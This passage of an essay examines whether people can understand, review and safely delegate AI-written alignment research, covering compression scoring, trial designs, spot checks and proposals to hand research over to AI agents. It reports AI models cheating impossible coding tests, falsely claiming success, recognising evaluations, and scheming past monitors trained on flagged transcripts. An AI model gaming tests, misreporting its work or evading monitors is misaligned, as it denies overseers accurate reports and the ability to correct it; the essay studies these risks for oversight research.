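All these methods take longer than plain reading, and AI agents may produce far more research than anyone could read even once. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests reducing the amount to read through what it calls compactification. An agent would periodically write a few new papers designed to capture the findings of a large body of research, and human reviewers would study them closely. Having an agent pick the most important existing papers instead would require people to trust its choice.

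The proposal includes a way to score the new papers. A separate agent reads only the new papers and predicts the conclusions of the original research. Suppose agents have written 1,000 papers and one agent compresses them into five. If the second agent can predict 900 of the 1,000 conclusions, the five papers have kept most of the information. Developers could train agents to raise this score.

The score is somewhat like a new-case test. Five papers don't have room for 1,000 separate verdicts, so a good set has to contain principles from which a reader can work out the rest. An agent that writes vague or padded summaries would score badly, however pleasant they were to read.

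However, the score measures what another AI can do with the papers. That AI may already know things that human readers don't, in which case training would reward leaving those things out. It may also pick up meanings that people would miss, as Gemma did with the word "lack". A model trained to write papers that inform an AI could fill them with such shorthand.

A high score also does not measure whether the original research was right. If 300 of the 1,000 papers share a mistaken assumption, the best compression will reproduce it. Reviewers might find the mistake more easily in five papers than in 1,000, but only if they understand the five well enough to question them.

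Researchers could test how well the score tracks human understanding by writing, say, 20 compressions of the same research and giving each to both an AI and a group of people. If the compressions that help the AI most also help people most, developers could rely on the AI score and test people only occasionally. They would have to repeat the comparison after training on the score, since training may produce compressions that help the AI but not people. Conceptual research would be the hardest case, because experts may disagree about how valuable a paper's conclusion is even when everyone can predict it.

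### A trial for conceptual texts

No trial has tested any of these methods on conceptual alignment research. The first trial should establish how much readers gain from an AI's analysis, using the measures of transfer and illusion described earlier.

The researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. One group would read an AI's analysis of a confusing question, and another would read a human expert's analysis. A control group would spend the same amount of time on the question and existing human writing about it. *StudentBench* (2026) used a similar design to compare AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for a graduate admissions exam, and found equivalent gains from the two kinds of tutoring. The expert's analysis is needed because readers might learn little from any text on the subject, and without that comparison, the researchers could wrongly attribute the poor result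 to the AI. Neither group reading an analysis should know who wrote it.

Everyone would predict their score before the test, as in the fractions experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026). People in that experiment practised with or without an AI, then predicted how many of six questions they would get right unaided.

The new-case test should come at least a week later, to check whether any benefit lasts. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), talking to an AI weakened people's belief in false stories, but over four weeks they did not become better at spotting such stories by themselves. The questions would resemble those about the corroded button wire but must be new to readers of both texts, and the people who wrote the texts should never see them. Testers should also try the questions out on people first, because *Student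 Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites studies in which students sometimes scored lower on AI-written questions even though experts had reviewed the questions favourably.

Participants would also get an argument in which the testers had planted a mistake. For instance, the testers might write that five safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and multiply these to get a 0.03% chance that all five miss it. An earlier paragraph would mention that all five tests rely on the same method, so they could easily all fail together. Some passages should contain no mistake, so participants can't do well by objecting to everything.

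The number of participants depends on how small a difference the trial should be able to detect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (called 80% power), an approximate formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A difference of half a standard deviation requires about 64 people per group, or 192 in all. A fifth of a standard deviation requires about 394 per group, or 1,182 in all. (The exact method adds one or two people to the formula's result.) To detect an advantage as small as the one Asher and colleagues found for questions over explanations, each group would need roughly 270.

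There may not be enough conceptual alignment researchers for this trial. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 300 and that 100 agree to take part. Each group would have about 33 people, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most of the benefits that experimenters have found for any kind of AI explanation. Researchers in a small field also talk to each other, so people in different groups might discuss the question during the week before the test. Anyone who has already read the analysis can't be in the control group.

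A crossover design would help because each participant serves as their own comparison. Everyone would read an AI's analysis of one question, read an expert's analysis of another, and think about a third without reading an analysis, with the questions rotating among the three conditions. If participants' scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 people in total would be enough to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two conditions, and about 200 to detect a difference of 0.2. The testers would have to find three confusing questions of roughly equal difficulty and write a separate test for each.

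Researchers could recruit people from outside the field, such as philosophy students or software engineers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* recommends studying tasks that experts can judge easily but others can't, so that experts can supply the right answers. It also suggests using research completed after an AI's training data ended. A trial could ask an AI to analyse a confusion that specialists recently cleared up, without access to their solution, and then grade readers against that solution.

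A trial with outsiders could be large enough to compare the remedies with each other, but its results might not hold for specialists, who, like Boyd's experienced boxer, need less spelled out. Specialists may also find it harder than newcomers to abandon the assumption that the text argues against, because they may have spent years building on it.

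## Is conceptual alignment research harder to delegate than empirical research?

Readers can miss much of an AI's analysis even when somebody has designed good exercises for them. If so, people can probably hand empirical alignment research to AI more easily than conceptual research, for the following reasons:

1. People can often use an empirical finding as a verdict, acting on it without knowing why it is true.
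2. People use a deconfusion by thinking differently afterwards, which requires understanding.
3. So if understanding does not pass from an AI's text to its readers, an empirical finding keeps most of its value and a deconfusion loses most of its value.
4. The readers also lose the ability to check the deconfusion. Anyone with the equipment can rerun an experiment, but people can only check a conceptual analysis by thinking it through, and they can't do that with an idea they haven't grasped.

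The argument is mostly sound, but every step has exceptions, so some empirical work is nearly as hard to delegate as conceptual work.

### Findings that work as verdicts

AI agents can already do some empirical alignment research whose results people can use without understanding them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to ten common faults of language models, such as lying under pressure, with five agents working in parallel on each fault. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

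The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If a model answers honestly 50% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the product of their scores. A method that closes 90% of one gap and 40% of the other scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. One that closes 90% of the first gap and none of the second scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

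The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's stated belief) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how success is measured). For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then collected ideas from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the people worked on, although the people had one attempt and the agents had about 150.

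A company could adopt one of these methods without knowing why it works. The agents tried 1,601 methods and wrote a short paper on each, but nobody has to read the papers to find the highest-scoring method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner consider such work comparatively safe to automate because it relies on a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, to test whether a fix works.

But people had already done the conceptual work. They had decided what counts as sycophancy, built the benchmarks, and published most of the ideas the agents relied on. The revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports that 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that builds on an earlier published method. It also reports that improvements did not generalise when agents worked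 on a single benchmark, so the result depended on people choosing several good ones. The new title limits the claim to faults that people have already described well, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts the design of benchmarks and other measures as conceptual work. The same people now tend to design the measures and run the experiments, but AI could take over everything except the design first, since the design is often the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt says this could go wrong if people became better at devising training that makes a system aligned than at measuring whether it is aligned. Agents that maximized the best available measure would then produce worse systems than people who followed their own judgement about training.

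### Experiments that need interpretation

People can misinterpret a well-run experiment. The alignment researcher John Wentworth once looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that the answer depends on the method. Wentworth's explanation is that one team measured how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between the cells and implicitly treated that as reabsorption. Repeating the experiment can't expose this mistake, because the measurement itself is accurate.

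Wentworth used the example to argue that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual work. Carlsmith replied that his division is about how people can evaluate a claim, and that an experiment could plausibly settle whether the two processes take different times once somebody suggests that they do. His reply answers the objection to his definition, but it doesn't make the finding easier to delegate, because somebody still has to suspect the assumption before anyone can test it. A person who has received only the number has no reason to suspect it.

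Alignment researchers can't put a possibly dangerous AI where it could cause a disaster and watch what it does. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that in most of their experiments they have to measure substitutes, such as how honestly a model answers in a test, and then judge how much the results reveal about the behaviour they care about. The paper also points out that tasks that seem routine involve many small judgements. For example, an agent that writes a test for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective, might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

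Suppose the model shows no sign of scheming in 1,000 runs of this test. Anyone can confirm that result, but a company deciding whether to release the model needs to know that it does not scheme at all, and the runs give little support for that. People can easily use an empirical finding as a verdict when they care about the measured quantity itself, as when an engineer wants fewer sycophantic answers. When the measurement stands in for something else, the reader has to understand how the two are connected.

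### Conceptual results that people can use without understanding

Some conceptual work, however, does produce a result that people can use without following the argument behind it. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. To prove this, Turing first had to define precisely what a mechanical procedure is, which was a deconfusion in Soares's sense. A manager who has never seen the proof can use the result to reject a proposal for software that would make this determination for every program.

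The result rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program stops, such as one that counts down from ten. The same manager could also misuse the result by concluding that nobody can prove how any program will behave.

People can also pass on a definition as a formula. Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits how much published statistics can depend on any one person's data. If the limit is a factor of two, a result with a 10% chance of appearing without your data can have at most a 20% chance with it. An engineer can protect people by installing software that enforces the limit, without understanding the idea behind it. But someone who takes "private" in its everyday sense will expect too much protection. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can infer that smokers who never took part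 are at higher risk, and differential privacy doesn't prevent that.

A proof settles Turing's theorem, so the theorem doesn't count as conceptual research under Carlsmith's division. As with logical induction, the choice of definition is the only part people have to judge by thinking about it. Theorems are therefore weak counterexamples to the argument. A better counterexample is a practical rule that neither a proof nor an experiment supports.

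Suppose an AI concludes that a company should never penalise a model for behaviour that a monitor flags, because the model may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect. The company can follow this rule without understanding the reason for it. Then an engineer suggests deleting every flagged transcript and training the model on the rest. The remaining transcripts include any misbehaviour the monitor missed, so training on them could teach the model to misbehave in those ways. People who understand the reason for the rule can see this problem, but others may approve the plan because it doesn't penalise the model.

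People can therefore get some value from a deconfusion that ends in a rule even if they don't understand it, at least in the cases that the rule's wording covers. When there is no such rule, as with an attempt to say what an agent is, people who don't understand the result lose most of its value, because its only use is in their later thinking.

Not every reader has to understand an analysis for the group to benefit from it. If three researchers out of thirty understand it, they may be able to turn it into experiments whose results the other twenty-seven can use. Carlsmith notes that some early ideas about using AI to help people supervise AI were hard to test at first and became easier to test as models improved. But the group has to know which three to rely on. If all thirty feel that they understand, only something like a test on new cases will identify the three who do.

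### Automating empirical research first

Carlsmith in fact distinguishes three ways of judging research, and most empirical alignment work falls in the middle.

| How people judge the work | Example from alignment | How well people do it |
|---|---|---|
| They check whether one number improved | Does a new training method reduce sycophantic answers? | Very well |
| They ask whether the experiment was good, what explains the result and what else it predicts, as in biology or physics | Why does training on insecure code make a model misbehave elsewhere? | Fairly well, with much agreement among experts |
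| They think about it and argue | What is an agent? | Poorly, with disagreements that persist |

The last column is his reading of history. Physicists and biologists have made a lot of progress that nearly all experts recognise, whereas philosophers, people who forecast the distant future and people who argue about politics have made some progress but still disagree about a lot. He worries that people won't be able to tell which of an AI's conceptual research is good. He doesn't conclude that AI systems will be bad at it. In 2025 he already thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he pointed out that conceptual work has the advantage of not having to wait for experiments.

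He therefore proposes that AI systems take over empirical alignment research first and use it to find out when people can trust them with conceptual work. Some of this research would improve how people judge work, for example by having one AI criticise another's argument. The rest would study the AI systems to predict how they behave where nobody can check. For example, if people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and see whether it stays reliable at level 2, which gives them some evidence about level 3.

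An AI that has learned to give correct answers would pass this test, but so might one that has learned to give convincing answers. The two would give much the same answers at levels 1 and 2, where people can recognise mistakes, but would differ at level 3, where a wrong answer can convince people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes the general point that people can't directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if they can't judge performance on it.

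Carlsmith acknowledges a similar limit on helping the judges. A large team of untrained people could probably not assess new research in string theory, even with the work divided into small tasks and AI systems debating each point for them. He is more hopeful about alignment because, at first, experts would only have to judge work at the level of the best human researchers. He is cautiously optimistic that current kinds of empirical work, without major untestable breakthroughs, are enough to build AI systems that do alignment research as well as those researchers. He assumes that getting from there to a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, will require more conceptual research.

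*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields. If that is right, companies that want to use AI to cure cancer will have to solve many of the same problems in judging the AI's work, and alignment researchers can borrow their solutions.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK institute's alignment team, argues that alignment research may lack feedback that is both direct and safe. A company can train an AI to make money by starting it with pretend money and then moving it to a real account, where it risks only a financial loss. Even vague tasks, such as writing a good document on company culture, eventually affect profits. The corresponding test in alignment would be to release a superintelligence and see whether a catastrophe follows, and nobody could learn from that mistake.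 This problem affects empirical as well as conceptual research, because it arises whenever a claim is about future models rather than today's, which people can test directly.

### The ignorant client

People who delegate conceptual work also have to decide what to ask for. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who outsource alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position.

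Even an honest and capable expert may fail to solve the client's problem, either by guessing wrong about what the client needs or because both mistakenly think they have understood each other. A less honest expert can supply something that only looks right. The client also needs expertise to choose the expert. With AI, the equivalent of hiring the wrong person is rewarding the wrong behaviour during training. Worst of all, clients who don't notice a failure have no reason to try again.

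In Wentworth's own example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A researcher examines the model's internal workings and accurately reports that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. The researcher's boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer, but the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. This mistake applies better to the raw language models of the time than to today's assistants, and Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. Still, the example shows how someone can draw a dangerous conclusion from a true finding because they don't have the concept that an AI's answer can be uninformative even when the AI isn't lying.

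He advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves first. He thinks partial knowledge helps, since a boss who had thought about other ways a model could fail would be more likely to notice the error.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replies that Wentworth has neglected the main reason for hope, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. She argues that if this were mostly false, open debate would hardly work, and someone who had solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone with a wrong solution. She thinks neither is the case.

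Kosoy writes that developers could train an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible, but could confirm that it does so only on subjects they can already judge, and its explanations might be worse on alignment. A company might also ask its own AI for a plan and follow it recklessly. She expects some benefit from outsourcing if people move one step at a time, think about each proposal for a long time, and have strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

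The mathematicians who improved on AI proofs took much less time to understand the results than the field had spent failing to find them, which supports Kosoy's principle. But an idea that is easier to understand than to invent can still be hard to understand well. Hodges's correspondents, for example, studied Cantor's argument and still misunderstood it. Delegation is safe only if readers understand an analysis well enough to find its errors, and Kosoy's comparison doesn't show how often they will.

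Finding what an analysis leaves out is especially hard. Wentworth has observed that when an AI says an analysis lacks a particular important idea, he can usually check whether it does, but he can't check an AI's claim that the analysis looks complete. Models have sometimes approved his work without mentioning that it rested on a serious confusion. With utility indifference, someone told to consider whether the agent would repair the shutdown button can work out the answer from the formula in a minute, but no calculation shows that there are no further problems.

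People can better judge how much to trust an AI reviewer when it reports no gaps if they test it on analyses from which they have deliberately removed something. Suppose that 30 of 100 analyses have a serious gap, and that the reviewer finds 90% of such gaps and never invents one. It will pass 73 analyses, 3 of which have a gap, so it will be wrong about 4% of the time when it reports none. If it finds only half the gaps, it will pass 85 analyses, and 15 of these, or about 18%, will have one. A detection rate measured this way holds only for the kinds of gap that the testers knew how to create. Empirical research has the same difficulty. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* points out that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is so new that nobody has built a benchmark for it.

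### Errors that survive review

The UK institute's *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* goes further and argues that even a mainly empirical programme could end in false confidence without any sabotage by the AI agents. In such a programme, agents and people produce evidence about the next AI system and combine it into an overall estimate of how likely that system is to be scheming. This requires what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong.

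Human researchers make such errors too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and physicists abandoned this idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because people could keep testing their ideas. An alignment programme might not have time to recover if a mistaken estimate led people to release a dangerous system.

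The institute expects AI errors to be harder to find than human ones, partly because of how developers train the agents. If people reward research that they judge to be good, training removes only the errors they notice. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 slips in arithmetic, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 bad assumptions, of which they catch 10%. They find 100 errors and miss 100. Training then removes 90% of the slips but none of the bad assumptions. Reviewers now find only 19 errors, so the work seems five times better to them, though they still miss 91.

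Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for, such as the revealing file name. They may produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, or use arguments that nobody can follow. The institute cites evidence that models cut corners more on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and the institute accepts that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. In the experiment on ten faults, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts. In two thirds of these cases, agents were rerunning the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Such reruns are easy to recognise in a log, but a bad assumption would not show up there.

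People can also combine correct papers wrongly. The institute imagines ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the system looks very safe. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, they could all be misleading for the same reason. One AI model may also have written all ten. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* warns that such shared errors could be embedded throughout the research process, with nothing independent to correct them.

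Carlsmith agrees that using experimental results to make a case for safety is partly conceptual work, but he doubts it requires great advances. Automating empirical research first can therefore postpone the conceptual judgement and give people better evidence for it, but somebody still has to decide what the evidence means.

### What understanding is worth to a reviewer

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much it can matter whether reviewers understand what they read. Suppose an AI writes 100 conceptual analyses, of which 80 are right, and reviewers accept all the right ones. If the reviewers understand the analyses and catch 70% of the 20 wrong ones, they accept 6 wrong analyses. If they only feel that they understand and catch 20%, they accept 16.

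| | Reviewers who understand | Reviewers who only feel they do |
|---|---|---|
| Right analyses accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong analyses accepted | 6 | 16 |
| Share of accepted analyses that are wrong | 6 ÷ 86 ≈ 7% | 16 ÷ 96 ≈ 17% |
| Chance that five accepted analyses are all right | (80 ÷ 86)⁵ ≈ 70% | (80 ÷ 96)⁵ ≈ 40% |

With no review, 20% of the analyses would be wrong. Reviewers who only feel that they understand hardly improve on that, since 16 of the 96 analyses they approve are wrong, compared with 6 of the 86 approved by reviewers who understand better. A company that judged its AI by its approval rate would get a better impression from the reviewers who understood less, and if it trained the AI on their approval, it would reward 10 more wrong analyses.

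The last row matters when a plan fails if any one of several conclusions is wrong. It assumes that errors in the analyses are independent. If all five analyses share an assumption, they are more likely to be right or wrong together. This improves the odds for a plan that needs all five to be right, but it removes most of the protection against error when people treat the five as separate arguments for one conclusion. The five safety tests that all relied on the same method had this problem.

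Now suppose the AI produces 100 experimental results instead, again with 80 right, and that rerunning the experiments exposes 60% of the wrong ones before review. That leaves 8 wrong results. Reviewers who only feel that they understand would accept 6.4 of these on average, and about 7% of the results they accept would be wrong. This matches the error rate of the people who understood the conceptual analyses, because the reruns made up for the reviewers' lack of understanding.

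Rerunning an experiment helps reviewers only when it exposes the error. If all 20 wrong results come from a test that measures the wrong thing, every rerun will reproduce them, and 17% of what the same reviewers accept will be wrong, the same share as for the conceptual analyses.

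## Do people still need to understand if AI systems do the later work too?

The reviewers in that example matter because people will act on what they approve. But an AI that can write a clarifying analysis may also be able to use it. After working out why an indifferent agent neglects its shutdown button, the AI could design a better agent, test it and move on to the next problem. If AI systems take every later step, a human reader who missed the point wouldn't delay the work. This objection is a bigger threat to the case for human understanding than any doubt about how much readers learn, because it would hold even if they learned nothing.

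### How far delegation has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work under human supervision. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish such measures regularly. The 26% figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much conceptual research Claude leads.

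METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Globaia adds that the gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. That may not last, since an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has Claude leading Anthropic's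 research by the middle of 2027.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore can't see most of the reasons for those conclusions, even if they could understand them.

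At Anthropic, people still choose most of the problems and judge the results. The company's *When AI builds itself* defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of its staff thought Claude's code had roughly caught up with human code by May 2026. But Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. One employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

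That is one person's bad experience on one day, but the direction is worrying. Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and review the AI's code instead. Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that a company could end up relying on people to review code after taking away the work that taught them to find errors.

Anthropic also measures how well it can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do, and it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These safeguards are useful, but people can stop an agent without understanding what it has discovered. A company could check whether its researchers still follow the work by testing whether they can apply their own team's recent results to new cases.

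### Grounds to trust the process

People often rely on experts without understanding their reasons, and perhaps they could rely on AI systems that do research the same way. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a modest version of this in 2022. His "minimal viable product" for alignment was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more ideas at once.

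Leike is optimistic mainly because he thinks evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one, and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours he said this is true of alignment research too. His plan still requires people to recognise a good proposal, perhaps with help from an AI they trust. He argues that if they can't do this, they won't be able to adopt good proposals from other people either.

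He is right about that, but even a million AI proposals wouldn't make up for poor judgement in reviewing them. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is excellent, and one in 1,000 is wrong in a way that reviewers can't detect. Reviewers who keep everything that looks excellent will keep about ten wrong proposals for every right one, no matter how many the AI writes. In the forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter shares Leike's hopes but warns that delegation can fail in many ways. The commenter considers it about as important for people to do alignment research in advance as to get good research out of early AI systems.

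Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wants to go further and hand his own job to AI. He calls the handover "passing the buck", and says it has happened once AI agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. A company could reach this point without deciding to. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, people might still approve each one, but even 21 full-time reviewers would have only about a minute per task.

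Clymer asks whether a handover is safer than leaving people in charge, not whether it is perfectly safe, since people also make mistakes and leak secrets. He says the agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires, and must remain at least as safe as those people until the task is finished. Developers could test capability by removing a year's safety research from the training data and asking the agents to rediscover it.

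He expects the second condition to be harder to verify, and suggests several kinds of evidence for it:

- The agents are not faking good behaviour, and they actively check each other for signs of drift.
- The agents watch each other so closely that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to cause harm.
- AI systems working under human supervision have already studied the handover so thoroughly that more human research would add little.
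- The agents have something to gain from behaving well, such as payment for catching others that misbehave.

In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's coauthors on *Corrigibility*, asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could ever be justified in trusting an AI's arguments. He imagined a foundation in 2020 that expects human-level AI around 2050. It offers a prize for criticism, but its judges always give the prize to someone who thinks the danger is even smaller than the foundation does. An AI trained on those judges' approval would not learn to tell the foundation that it was wrong.

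Clymer replied that developers could move in small steps. They might train an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it would then build and check a simulation of six months' work, and after seven doublings the simulation would cover 32 years. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving what matters, all seven would succeed only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Clymer doesn't think errors have to accumulate like this, because faithful simulations would look for small faults and repair them. He says he doesn't know whether they would succeed.

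Another commenter asked what developers should do when they catch a simulation planning to deceive them, since training against signs of deception may only teach it to hide those signs. Clymer agreed that people need to solve this problem before they hand work over to AI systems, and thinks they can make progress on it through careful experiments.

### Deciding when to hand over

Someone would then have to judge when the problem was solved, which means deciding whether a model might be faking good behaviour and whether its tests were enough like the work it would do unsupervised. Experiments can inform both decisions but can't settle them, so people would have to use their own judgement to decide when AI systems could take over. This is the best reason to think that people need some understanding first.

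Asking an AI adviser whether to defer to it doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a developer with no reason yet to trust the adviser has no reason to trust its answer. This is one of Clymer's strategies, but he points out that the developer wouldn't know which considerations the adviser ought to think through. He writes that human researchers would ideally understand for themselves what the delegated task involves.

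He also suggests a way for people to check a body of research that is too large to read. The agents would arrange it as a hierarchy of claims, and a person could check each claim against its stated evidence and assumptions. People would examine a few parts of it, ask whether the agents had considered a particular objection, and be shown where in the records the agents had done so.

Spot checks catch common faults better than rare ones. If 100 of 10,000 tasks contain a serious error, a reviewer who examines 100 tasks at random has nearly a two-thirds chance of seeing at least one. If only ten do, the chance is about 10%, or about 5% if the reviewer recognises such errors only half the time. Spot checks help even less with the omissions that worried Wentworth, because people have to think of an objection before they can ask about it.

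The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen doubts, for a different reason, that people can treat AI systems like other experts. Scientists constantly depend on results they can't repeat themselves. On her account, they can trust each other because colleagues can examine their methods, challenge their judgements and hold them responsible. Nobody can hold an AI responsible, so she thinks people can rely on it but not trust it.

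A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that delegating work to an AI requires trust, but denies that the AI has to be a moral agent. The writer considers AI systems that evaluate the alignment of other models, which can easily test those models against a given standard. Deciding what counts as misalignment is harder to delegate, because there is no independent standard to check the answer against. The writer proposes trusting an AI with this decision if it can handle cases that its rules don't settle, does so predictably, and allows people to identify and correct its mistakes.

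The writer concedes that today's models have trouble meeting the requirement about mistakes. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, declined to make a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Even if an AI never detected a test, people would have to meet part of the requirement themselves. They can't correct a mistake in a definition of misalignment unless they understand the definition well enough to see the mistake. Under the proposal, people would still need to understand some of the work, though less than they would without it.

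### Questions about what people value

In the cases discussed so far, the AI's conclusions are right or wrong whatever people think of them. In a later essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers questions where this may not be true. He describes much of philosophy as working out how to extend concepts beyond the cases people learned them from. For example, everyday morality is clear about lying to a friend for money, but less clear about using pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend it. People may still want the extension to follow their own way of reflecting, even though they can't say exactly what that is.

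An AI might reason without any error of fact or logic and still reach conclusions that people would reject after careful thought. Carlsmith finds it plausible that different alien species would arrive at similar methods for judging whether a new technology is safe, but he is less confident that they would arrive at the same ethics. He therefore wants AI systems to do what he calls human-like philosophy. He expects advanced systems to be capable of it, and thinks the main difficulty will be getting them to do it. This is especially hard to check in ethics, because later events never show whether a moral conclusion was right, as they do for a forecast.

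Carlsmith's standard doesn't require people to do the reflecting themselves. An AI that accurately worked out how they would extend their concepts, and acted on that, would meet it. He also doesn't think anyone has to settle the great questions of ethics before building advanced AI. People regularly get philosophical questions wrong and recover, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. He would first build systems that don't go rogue, then use them to work out how to handle the more delicate questions.

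Manipulation is an exception, because people will need protection from it while they are still working with AI on everything else. It also matters directly for transfer. An AI might predict that a reader will accept its analysis only if a certain example comes first. Putting the example first is good teaching if it helps the reader see why the analysis is right, but it looks like manipulation if it would also have worked for a false analysis. Many cases fall in between, and readers can't tell them apart by whether the text made them feel they understood. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will have to extend the idea of manipulation to cases that people can't understand, in ways that people would endorse.

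The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people should delegate questions of value to AI systems too, because these systems could become wiser and more virtuous than people and could decide faster when events move quickly. Before a handover, the blogger would require them to be demonstrably aligned, good at philosophy, stable in their preferences but open to argument, and tested on smaller decisions.

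An example from population ethics shows what would be at stake. One possible world has 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 each, and another has 10 people with a welfare of 90 each. Totalism adds up welfare, so it favours the first world by 1,000 to 900. A critical-level theory subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare before adding. With a threshold of 5, the first world scores 1,000 × (1 − 5) = −4,000 and the second scores 10 × (90 − 5) = 850, so this theory favours the second. No experiment can show which theory is right, and philosophers who have spent their careers on the question disagree.

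Bentham's Bulldog thinks people are unlikely to get such questions right, and would probably ignore an AI that did, because they seldom defer to experts on non-empirical matters. On this view, poor transfer is a reason to let AI systems decide instead of advise. The argument is strongest if there are moral truths to find. If there aren't, Bentham's Bulldog would have AI systems compromise among the theories people would hold after ideal reflection, with each theory weighted by how many people would hold it. That again raises Carlsmith's problem of deciding what counts as reflecting well and whose way of reflecting to use.

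The proposed tests also depend on human understanding. One is to ask professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best people. Their answers would be weak evidence if they were impressed by the AI's arguments but couldn't follow them.

### Who has to understand, and what

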